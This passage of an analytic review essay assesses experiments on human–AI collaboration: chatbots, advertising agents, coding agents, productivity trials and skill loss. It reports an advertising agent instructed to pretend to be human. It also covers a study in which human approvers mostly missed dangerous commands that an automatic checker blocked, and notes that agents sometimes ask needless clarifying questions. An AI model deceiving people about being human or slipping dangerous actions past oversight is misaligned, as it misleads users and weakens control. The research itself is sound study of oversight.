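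Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast as evidence that back-and-forth conversation makes the difference. The comparison does not establish this, because the two datasets involve different tasks, people and AI systems. More importantly, the label "got wrong" means something different in each dataset. Everyone who received one-way advice on a question the AI "got wrong" saw a wrong answer. In the chatbot data, the label means only that the model did badly on the letter-only test, so the chatbot may have given the right answer in the conversation. A fair test would give some people a chatbot's finished answer and have others discuss the same question with the same chatbot. The synthesis step in the diagnosis trial combined both, so it cannot separate their effects either.

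The order of the tasks is less of a problem. People always worked alone before they used the chatbot, so practice could have inflated the gain. But the group that answered more questions alone before chatting did slightly worse on the second set, which suggests tiredness rather than learning. The age of the models matters more, because current models would get nearly all of these questions right, leaving a person little to add on this kind of test.

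One-way advice can also improve without becoming a conversation. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show mathematically that a less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, and they made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative.

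### Training the AI to ask

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that in the *ChatBench* conversations, people adapted to the AI but it did not adapt to them. They argue that if both had adapted, some people should have gained unusually much on particular kinds of question. They found no such pattern across easy and hard questions, although their test could have missed a small one. This evidence is indirect, because a chatbot that adapted equally well to everyone would also produce no such pattern.

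The usual way of training language models gives a more direct reason to expect little adaptation. Developers mostly reward a model for how good its next reply is, which favours an immediate answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for where it leads:

1. The model writes a possible reply to a user.
2. A second language model, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation for a few turns.
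3. Software scores the whole conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, and subtracts points for length.
4. The average score over several such continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrongly writes the program to remove punctuation and common words as well. If a model first asks about the user's preferences, its reply contains no program and would score zero for correctness if judged alone. The reply scores well when the simulated conversation goes on to produce a working program.

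Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker of the two *ChatBench* models, in this way. With simulated users, its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16%. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

In a further test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original model, though one of them complained of having to repeat information. The third assistant, an untrained model told to ask questions, did worse, and one participant wrote that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The participants rated their own documents, and nobody wrote one without AI, so the study does not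 show whether people and AI together wrote better than either would alone.

An assistant that succeeds with simulated users may not succeed with real ones, as with the simulated patients in the medical scenarios. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. When the simulator was just a language model playing the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from records of real conversations, they preferred the trained assistant in 58.1%.

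Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to how language models play users. The models tend to be cooperative and clear, whereas real people leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and get frustrated. The *ChatBench* data support this. A simulator that was not trained on real conversations greatly overestimated how well people would do with a chatbot, because it did not make the mistakes people make.

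The result conflicts with *CollabLLM*, which used a role-playing model and still pleased real users. The two studies differ in the model they trained, the scoring and how people judged the assistants, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The better assistant in Suh and colleagues' study improved mainly in clarity, detail and sensitivity. On a separate set of real requests, its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly. Training of this kind may make a chatbot easier to work with but not help people solve problems that neither they nor the chatbot could solve alone.

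Researchers still often use models to play the part of users. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions, with GPT-4o playing a user whose goal is fully specified from the start. A real user may not know exactly what they want until someone asks.

A model can also learn to stop asking too soon. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which of several candidates a speaker means. In one training run, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that required two or three. With another training method, the model almost always kept asking until only one candidate remained. This works when the possible answers form a list, but a chatbot has no list of the symptoms a patient forgot to mention.

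## Advertising teams of people and AI agents

An AI agent can work directly on whatever it and its human partner are making, whereas the chatbots that helped people with exam questions could only reply to messages, leaving people to submit the answers. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent to make online advertisements. People with an agent produced 50% more ads each, with better text but worse images. When the researchers ran a sample of the ads on the social network X, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well.

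### The shared workspace

The participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. They earned $9 and could win a $100 prize for the number and quality of their ads. One side of the screen showed the current ad, with a headline, a main text, a description and an image, and the other side had a chat window. Each partner saw the other's changes immediately. For the image, partners could pick one of seven stock images or have OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 make a new one.

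The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds it received the current ad, the chat and a screenshot of the image, and could then send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. It therefore had considerable agency and as much control over the ad's content as its human partner, but only the person could decide that an ad was finished and submit it, which gave them authority over the result.

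The agent also had instructions to consult its partner before every action. These protected the person's authority less securely than the missing submit button, because the model could fail to follow them. The agent was also instructed to pretend to be human, but this rarely worked. In the closing survey, 94.5% of its partners recognised it as an AI, counting neutral answers as recognition.

In human teams, both partners had to confirm each submission, so either could block an ad. The experiment therefore changed both who the partner was and whether the person needed the partner's agreement.

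### More ads per person, fewer per team

| | Two people | Person and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Messages each person sent | about 22 | about 35 |
| Direct text edits by each person | about 1,400 | about 380 |
| Share of the text the partner wrote | 50% | 58% |

The 50% gain is per human worker. Two people together still submitted more ads than a person and an agent, so Ju and Aral conclude that the agent can partly substitute for a second person. But nobody in the experiment worked alone. Someone who did might also have made nearly six ads, since they would not have needed a partner's agreement. The experiment therefore cannot show augmentation, and without an agent-only group it cannot show synergy either.

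Ju and Aral also excluded 83 human-human sessions in which one partner dropped out, something an agent could not do. The remaining groups were similar in age, gender and employment, so the exclusions probably did not distort the comparison much.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Text from human–AI teams scored 0.32 points higher, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind of ad. Researchers call this unevenness in what AI does well a "jagged frontier". Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o writes well but is poor at judging which images appeal to people, whereas two people can discuss an image until both like it.

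Part of the text advantage may come from filling in more fields rather than from better writing. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an agent were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each of the three text fields.

The ads from human–AI teams were also more alike. Ju and Aral used software to represent the meaning of each ad's text as a list of numbers, then measured how far each ad was from the average for its kind of team. The distance was 0.09 smaller for human–AI teams, compared with a baseline of about 0.3 in the statistical model. Unfinished ads may again explain some of the extra variety among human teams' ads, because a half-empty ad can be far from the average.

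### The field test on X

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on X in 400 campaigns of five, showing each campaign in different postcode areas. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in how often people clicked, what each click cost (about $7.50) or how long readers then spent on the report. Based on the standard error, the click rate for human–AI ads was between 6% lower and 4% higher than for human ads.

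Ju and Aral argue that the agent's strength in text and weakness in images offset each other. Each extra point for text quality went with about 3.5% more clicks, and each extra point for image quality went with a cost per click about $0.18 lower, although the second relationship could be due to chance. Image ratings had no detectable relationship with the click rate, so there is little sign that worse images cancelled out a gain in clicks. A simpler explanation is that the gain was too small to detect, since a text advantage of 0.32 points corresponds to only about 1% more clicks, well within the test's margin of error.

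The agent has not been shown to cause that 1% either. The researchers did not vary text quality at random, so better-written ads may have had other advantages. X's software also chose who saw each ad, so the results depend on the audiences as well as the ads.

### How people worked with the agent

People working with an AI agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits. Ju and Aral also report 17% more delegation, meaning that agents wrote an average of 58% of their team's text, compared with 50% for human partners. The average in human teams is 50% by definition, because the two partners' shares add up to 100%.

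People in the photograph experiment delegated by clicking a button, but here a larger share for the agent does not mean that people asked it to write more. The measure also counts any sudden insertion of more than ten characters as the agent's, which could include text that people pasted in.

The researchers used another OpenAI model to sort the messages. Task-oriented messages were about the ad or how to make it, and interpersonal messages were social or emotional. With an agent, the share of task-oriented messages was 24% higher than in human teams, and the share of interpersonal messages was 19% lower. For example, one person asked the agent for a picture of a professional at a desk, while someone in a human team apologised for going to get coffee.

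Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, so they can attribute these differences to the partner. But the AI agent's instructions required it to ask questions and seek approval before each action, which naturally draws more replies. An agent with more freedom might have received fewer messages.

### Message style, delegation and results

People chose what to write and how much to leave to their partner, so the relationships between these choices and the results are only correlations. The table shows the differences associated with a 10-point larger share of each type of message.

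| | Ads per person | Text rating | Image rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, more task-oriented | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Human teams, more interpersonal | +0.42 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Human–AI teams, more task-oriented | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Human–AI teams, more interpersonal | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Friendly conversation was associated with more ads in human teams but slightly lower ratings in human–AI teams. Ju and Aral suggest that rapport helps people coordinate, whereas an agent does not need encouragement. The difference between the two kinds of team is clear, but it may have other causes. Human teams that worked smoothly may have had more time to chat because they needed to discuss the task less. People who were comfortable with AI may have given clearer instructions and also made better ads for other reasons. Similar doubts apply to the link between theory of mind and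 results with a chatbot.

Two of Ju and Aral's conclusions also go beyond these figures. They write that task-oriented communication made human–AI teams more productive, but the estimated difference is close to zero. They also write that teams with this style avoided uniformity, but message style had no detectable relationship with uniformity. The ads from these teams were probably about as similar to one another as those from other human–AI teams.

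The evidence on delegation is more consistent. Among people with an agent, when the agent's share of the text was 10 percentage points larger, text ratings were 0.03 points higher, but the ads were more uniform and each person produced 0.14 fewer of them. Image ratings did not clearly change. The text was probably both better and more uniform because GPT-4o wrote better copy than many participants and every team had the same model, so teams that kept more of its wording produced more similar ads. Ju and Aral suggest that people could come up with ideas among themselves before an agent starts writing, but they did not test this.

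People also seem to have delegated more after seeing good work. The agent's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after someone first praised its work than in the three minutes before. Human teams showed no such rise after praise.

### Matching the agent's personality to the person

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) examines a second random assignment, which gave the 1,258 people who worked with an agent different versions of it. Each agent was instructed to behave as if it were high or low in each of five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. This gives 32 possible profiles. A ten-question survey measured the participants' own traits.

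| Person | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | Overall quality 0.39 standard deviations lower |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | Overall quality 0.29 lower |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | Overall quality 0.26 lower |
| Extraverted | Extraverted | Better text |
| Conscientious | Conscientious or open | Better text and images |
| Open | Conscientious | Better text |

The results don't support a general rule of pairing people with agents of similar or opposite personality. Extraverted people, for example, wrote better text with extraverted agents, but open people wrote better text with conscientious ones. The three largest effects on overall quality, which combines the ratings for text, images and likelihood of clicking, were all harmful.

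The effect sizes in the table compare people at opposite ends of a scale. Making the agent conscientious had an effect on quality that was 0.39 standard deviations less favourable for the most extraverted people than for the least extraverted. Most people are closer together on the scale, and for two people one standard deviation apart in extraversion (about a fifth of the scale), the difference is roughly 0.08 standard deviations of quality.

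The instructions changed the agents' behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures of how they wrote. In the three worst pairings, the agents questioned their partners a little less and took direction a little more, so Ju and Aral suspect that being too compliant lowered quality.

Ju and Aral calculate that the largest pairing effect would change the click rate by about 2.7%. They estimated this by multiplying the effect on overall quality by a correlation between text quality and clicks, not by measuring the effect of matching. No participants were given agents chosen to suit them, and the researchers could not fully predict which pairings would work. A stronger test would use these results to match agents to new participants. Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest because they co-founded a company that offers AI personalisation.

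The agents in this experiment had 32 personality profiles, but their teams' ads were still more alike than those of human teams. Brief personality instructions were evidently not enough to prevent this here, although Ju and Aral cite research in which varied personalities made output less uniform.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble did include people who worked alone. In the study, published as *The Cybernetic Teammate* in *Organization Science* in June 2026, 791 employees spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had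 produced them or how.

| | Quality compared with a person alone (standard deviations) | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone wrote better proposals with AI than without it, and their proposals were about as good as those from pairs without AI. Adding a second person to an individual with AI made almost no difference to average quality. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over individuals with AI and pairs without it could be due to chance. The experiment did not include proposals made by AI alone, so it could not test for synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

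The AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague would have brought. When working alone without the AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared when they used the AI.

The groups with AI also had an hour of training in using it for such tasks, which may have contributed to the gain. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved and had once employed one of the researchers as a consultant, although the researchers say they kept full intellectual independence.

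People with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Picking at random would give 20%. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because their ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that an AI that tends to agree may weaken people's judgement, but note that participants may not have used it to choose.

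### Human pairs with more varied ideas

Researchers at Penn State University found an advantage for human partners. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, they randomly paired people with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The pairs thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and wrote short stories. Partners took turns, so each contributed about equally.

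*Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026) is an interview with two of the researchers for the university's news service. Human pairs found about 10 uses per object and human–AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas at first appeared more original, but they were about four times as long, at 13 words compared with 3. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

The main argument for human pairs is therefore that their ideas differed more from one another, a gap that widened as they went on. The similarity of the AI's suggestions explains only part of this gap, because people who worked with another person also produced more varied ideas of their own than people who worked with the AI. The researchers suggest that people may have been less engaged with an AI partner. Since the study compared only the two kinds of pair, it is unclear whether the AI made people's ideas less varied or a human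 partner made them more varied.

An experiment with 202 university students in Germany had a similar result. It compared students who worked with another person, ChatGPT or the internet, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* reports that the human pairs were more creative.

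### Why the conclusions differ

In the Procter & Gamble study, experts rated one finished proposal at a time, whereas the Penn State researchers measured the differences among many short ideas. An AI can make each proposal better and still make the proposals more alike. This happened at Procter & Gamble, where proposals written with AI were closer in meaning, even though the gap in quality between each group's best and worst ideas stayed about the same.

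The tasks also gave the AI different opportunities to help. A new product has to be technically feasible and appeal to customers, so a commercial employee can benefit from an AI's technical knowledge. Thinking of uses for a brick doesn't require that expertise. Detail is also useful in a product proposal, and proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those from people alone. Length does not seem to explain their higher ratings, because among people working without AI, longer proposals did not score better. In the brick task, extra words made an idea look more original than it was.

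People also had different amounts of control over the AI's contribution. At Procter & Gamble, they could ask for as many suggestions as they liked and reject or combine them, and many proposals consisted mostly of sentences from the AI. At Penn State, people and the AI took turns, so the AI supplied about half of the ideas whether or not its partner liked them. Taking turns made the comparison with human pairs fairer but gave people less chance to use the AI selectively.

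Uniformity may matter little to a company that wants one good proposal, even if that proposal resembles what other teams would have written. It could do more harm when a company collects hundreds of ideas in the hope of finding an unusual one, especially if all its employees use the same model. Ju and Aral's field test measured how individual ads performed, not whether a more varied set of ads would have reached more people, so it does not settle this question.

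## Who leads in everyday work with chatbots and coding agents

The researchers in the advertising experiment decided what the agent could do and who could submit an ad, but in everyday work people largely make such decisions themselves whenever they write a request or let an agent continue without approval. In records of real use, people lead most conversations with chatbots. With coding agents, they mostly decide what to build and let the agent decide how. The records rarely show whether the work was good, and the trials that measured speed or skill were small or short.

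### Who leads in a conversation

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data, but the Stanford University researchers worked independently. To protect users' privacy, a language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations.

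One of the labels was the level on the Human Agency Scale. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted (H4). In 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal input (H1 or H2). The remaining 10% or so involved either equal partnership or complete human control, although workers in many occupations had said in the 2025 survey that they wanted equal partnership.

The AI worked largely alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Nearly every kind of task had conversations across the whole scale, so the task alone did not determine who led.

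A person can lead a conversation while the AI supplies the judgement. For example, someone might describe their symptoms, ask follow-up questions and then do what the chatbot advises. Chat windows also make human leadership more likely, because the chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it. Many of the people who led gave little direction. Most stated a vague goal, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole result at once.

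People got more involved when more was at stake. About a third of the conversations had no task whose stakes the model could classify. Among the rest, 44% were "consequential", meaning that a mistake would affect outsiders, be hard to undo or be costly, and 12% were "high-stakes", such as drafting a contract or a regulatory filing. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, and 13% of people used the answer unchanged. For tasks with no lasting consequences, the figures were 6.5 turns and 21%.

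The share of people who substantially reworked the answer peaked at 60% on consequential tasks and fell to 52% on high-stakes ones, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But a person who doesn't yet understand a contract is right to ask about it before changing it, and the data don't include edits people made after leaving the chat.

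### Friction and recovery

Shao and colleagues define friction as anything in a conversation that blocks or slows the person's progress toward their goal, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding. They found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of these, the person and the AI both contributed, typically because the person left something out and the AI then guessed wrong. The AI alone caused it in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the person wanted, and the person alone caused it in 19.4%.

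Friction counted as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, such as when a failed repair helped a programmer understand a bug, and as unproductive if it led to confusion, delay or no progress. In a third of topics, including software debugging and brand design, friction was both common and often productive. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks. That is only mildly more than their share of topics, and the difference might only mean that they had more conversations than others. The researchers see a parallel with human teams, in which disagreement about the work can improve the result if the task is not routine.

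In 78.7% of conversations with friction, people took active steps to recover. About half of the time they repaired the problem directly, for instance by correcting the AI or pasting in a text it could not open, and 61.8% of these repairs ended productively. Some specific responses did better still:

- challenging the AI's reasoning (81.5% productive);
- asking for a simpler output (80.3%);
- correcting a factual error (76.8%).

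Rewording a request without changing its content worked less well. This fits the *ChatBench* conversations, in which people often left out information the chatbot needed, because rewording does not add missing information. But the success rates do not show that everyone should challenge the AI more. People can correct a factual error only if they know the fact, and those who know it may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

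The labels are uncertain. For each label, the researchers compared the model's choices with their own on just 10 conversations from another collection. The choices matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched every time. Because the researchers tested the instructions on the same conversations they used to improve them, the perfect score doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new conversations.

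The labels also describe the conversation, not its result. An exchange labelled "productive" may still have produced a bad contract, and an error that neither the person nor the labelling model detected would not count as friction. Finally, the data come from one company's chatbot and exclude its agents, which do a large and growing share of AI work.

### What people decide and what coding agents decide

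A coding agent can read files, change them, run programs and respond to the results between one human message and the next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each human message set off about ten actions by the agent.

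People who knew more about the task got more work from the AI per message. In a typical session, a novice's message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem rather than of programming, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce.

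Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without having produced any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. Working in software made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%.

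These comparisons account for the type and value of the work, but the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A session that went well could therefore make the person look more expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

### From approving each step to watching

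Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Users could also let it run without approval and interrupt it when they wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people with different amounts of experience. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving the user's message and stopping.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
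| Sessions in which the agent ran with no approvals | about 20% | more than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users trusted the agent with more and also stopped it more often, and these two changes are compatible. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch off approvals, they have the same authority but must exercise it by watching the work and stepping in.

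Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by interrupting because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of active monitoring. Another possible explanation is that experienced users set harder tasks, which need more human input. Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

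On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches. But in data from other companies' software that runs on Claude, people were involved in some way in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Like the stronger models in the maze game, Claude Code seems to have involved people more when it needed them, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

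People don't always mind when software takes the initiative. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve puzzles in which they slid cars around a board to free one of them. In one version, the software made some moves when players pressed a button. In the other, it stepped in after players had been idle for a length of time they had chosen beforehand. Performance was similar, but people who used the timer thought better of the AI. The timer gave the software some agency within limits the person had set, much as Horvitz proposed for LookOut. But this software always knew the shortest solution, so the result may not apply to an agent that can be wrong.

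### How well people approve

People are bad at approving every action, even though it looks like the stricter form of oversight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced one request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

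Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's auto mode, a separate AI system that checks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 that auto mode had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to just 89.6%.

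The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a checker could score well even if it often blocked harmless ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with the 1951 advice of Fitts and colleagues against using people to monitor machines.

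In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, the user has to approve actions again. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to software already in use.

Anthropic also argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because what matters is whether people can intervene when necessary. The experiment supports the objection to mandatory approval better than the claim about intervention, because it compared human approval with an automatic checker, not with a person who watches and interrupts. Watching an agent for hours also demands sustained attention.

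### Whether developers work faster

Developers' impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an AI evaluation group, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had shortened them by 20%.

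The size of the slowdown depends on how it is calculated. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, reports that total hours rose by 24%, a measure that gives more weight to long tasks. With a different correction for the small number of developers, the uncertainty interval just includes zero. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured. The result is also dated, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude models from early 2025.

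METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the experiment depended on developers doing about half of their tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which is the kind of task on which AI saves the most time. Another completed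 none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who used agents worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR is therefore considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks that the researchers choose, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

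Other methods give higher figures. Another METR analysis (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code records would have taken a person without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven METR staff members who did the work ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit.

Estimates of time saved can overstate what developers gain from AI, partly because people use it to write code they would not otherwise have written, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains about a similar estimate. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a small tool that would have taken a developer ten hours by hand. The time-saving factor is ten, but if the developer would never have spent ten hours on the tool, the agent has not saved them nine hours of work. It has given them a tool worth perhaps an hour or two of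 their time.

Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the 2025 trial in mind. Developers probably work faster with today's agents than with the tools of early 2025, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

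According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

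Success rates differed widely between tasks of similar length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher therefore can't decide from the overall rate alone whether to delegate a particular task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

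These figures are the company's own estimates, including how long each task would take a person. They also show only how often a person was unnecessary. The tasks on which people did step in are more relevant to how much a person adds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have turned a failure into a success, which could be evidence of synergy, but others may have made no difference. Telling which is which would require knowing what the agents would have done alone.

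### What happens to people's own skills

An agent that does more of the work leaves the person with less practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the immediate effects in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants did fraction problems or reading questions, some with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. For the fractions, the assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

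| Last three questions, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by people who had used AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved by people who had not | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped by people who had used AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped by people who had not | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could easily solve three because it gave them the answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by selecting people on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in that experiment was 6 points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

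In each experiment, roughly half of the gap in correct answers came from extra skipping and the rest from extra mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But participants' pay did not depend on right answers, and those who had just lost a helpful tool may simply have been annoyed.

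How people used the AI seems to have affected how well they later did without it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

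The experiments tested people immediately after a single short session, so they do not show whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over years of use. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Neither result shows that experienced professionals lose their skills.

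Some of METR's developers described losing patience in a way that resembles the skipping. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to a taxi service. That may be a sensible preference for a faster method rather than a loss of ability. But people who knew more about the task got more out of Claude Code. If they gained that knowledge by working without AI, delegating too much too early could leave later users less able to direct an agent.

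The conversation data are more encouraging. Shao and colleagues assessed teaching in conversations where the person seemed to be trying to learn or understand something, about 70% of the total. The AI taught in 67% of these, or nearly half of all conversations. Much of the teaching was about health or software, and only 15% was about schoolwork or university courses.

The label records how the AI presented its answer, such as step by step or with examples. It doesn't show whether the person read the explanation, understood it or could use it later. A worked solution to a fraction problem would probably count as step-by-step teaching, even if the person only copied the last line. In 19 countries with enough data, the AI taught at similar rates, but people in countries better prepared for AI more often tried to understand the answers and less often used them unchanged. To find out whether people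 had learned anything, researchers would need to test them without the AI, preferably days or weeks later.
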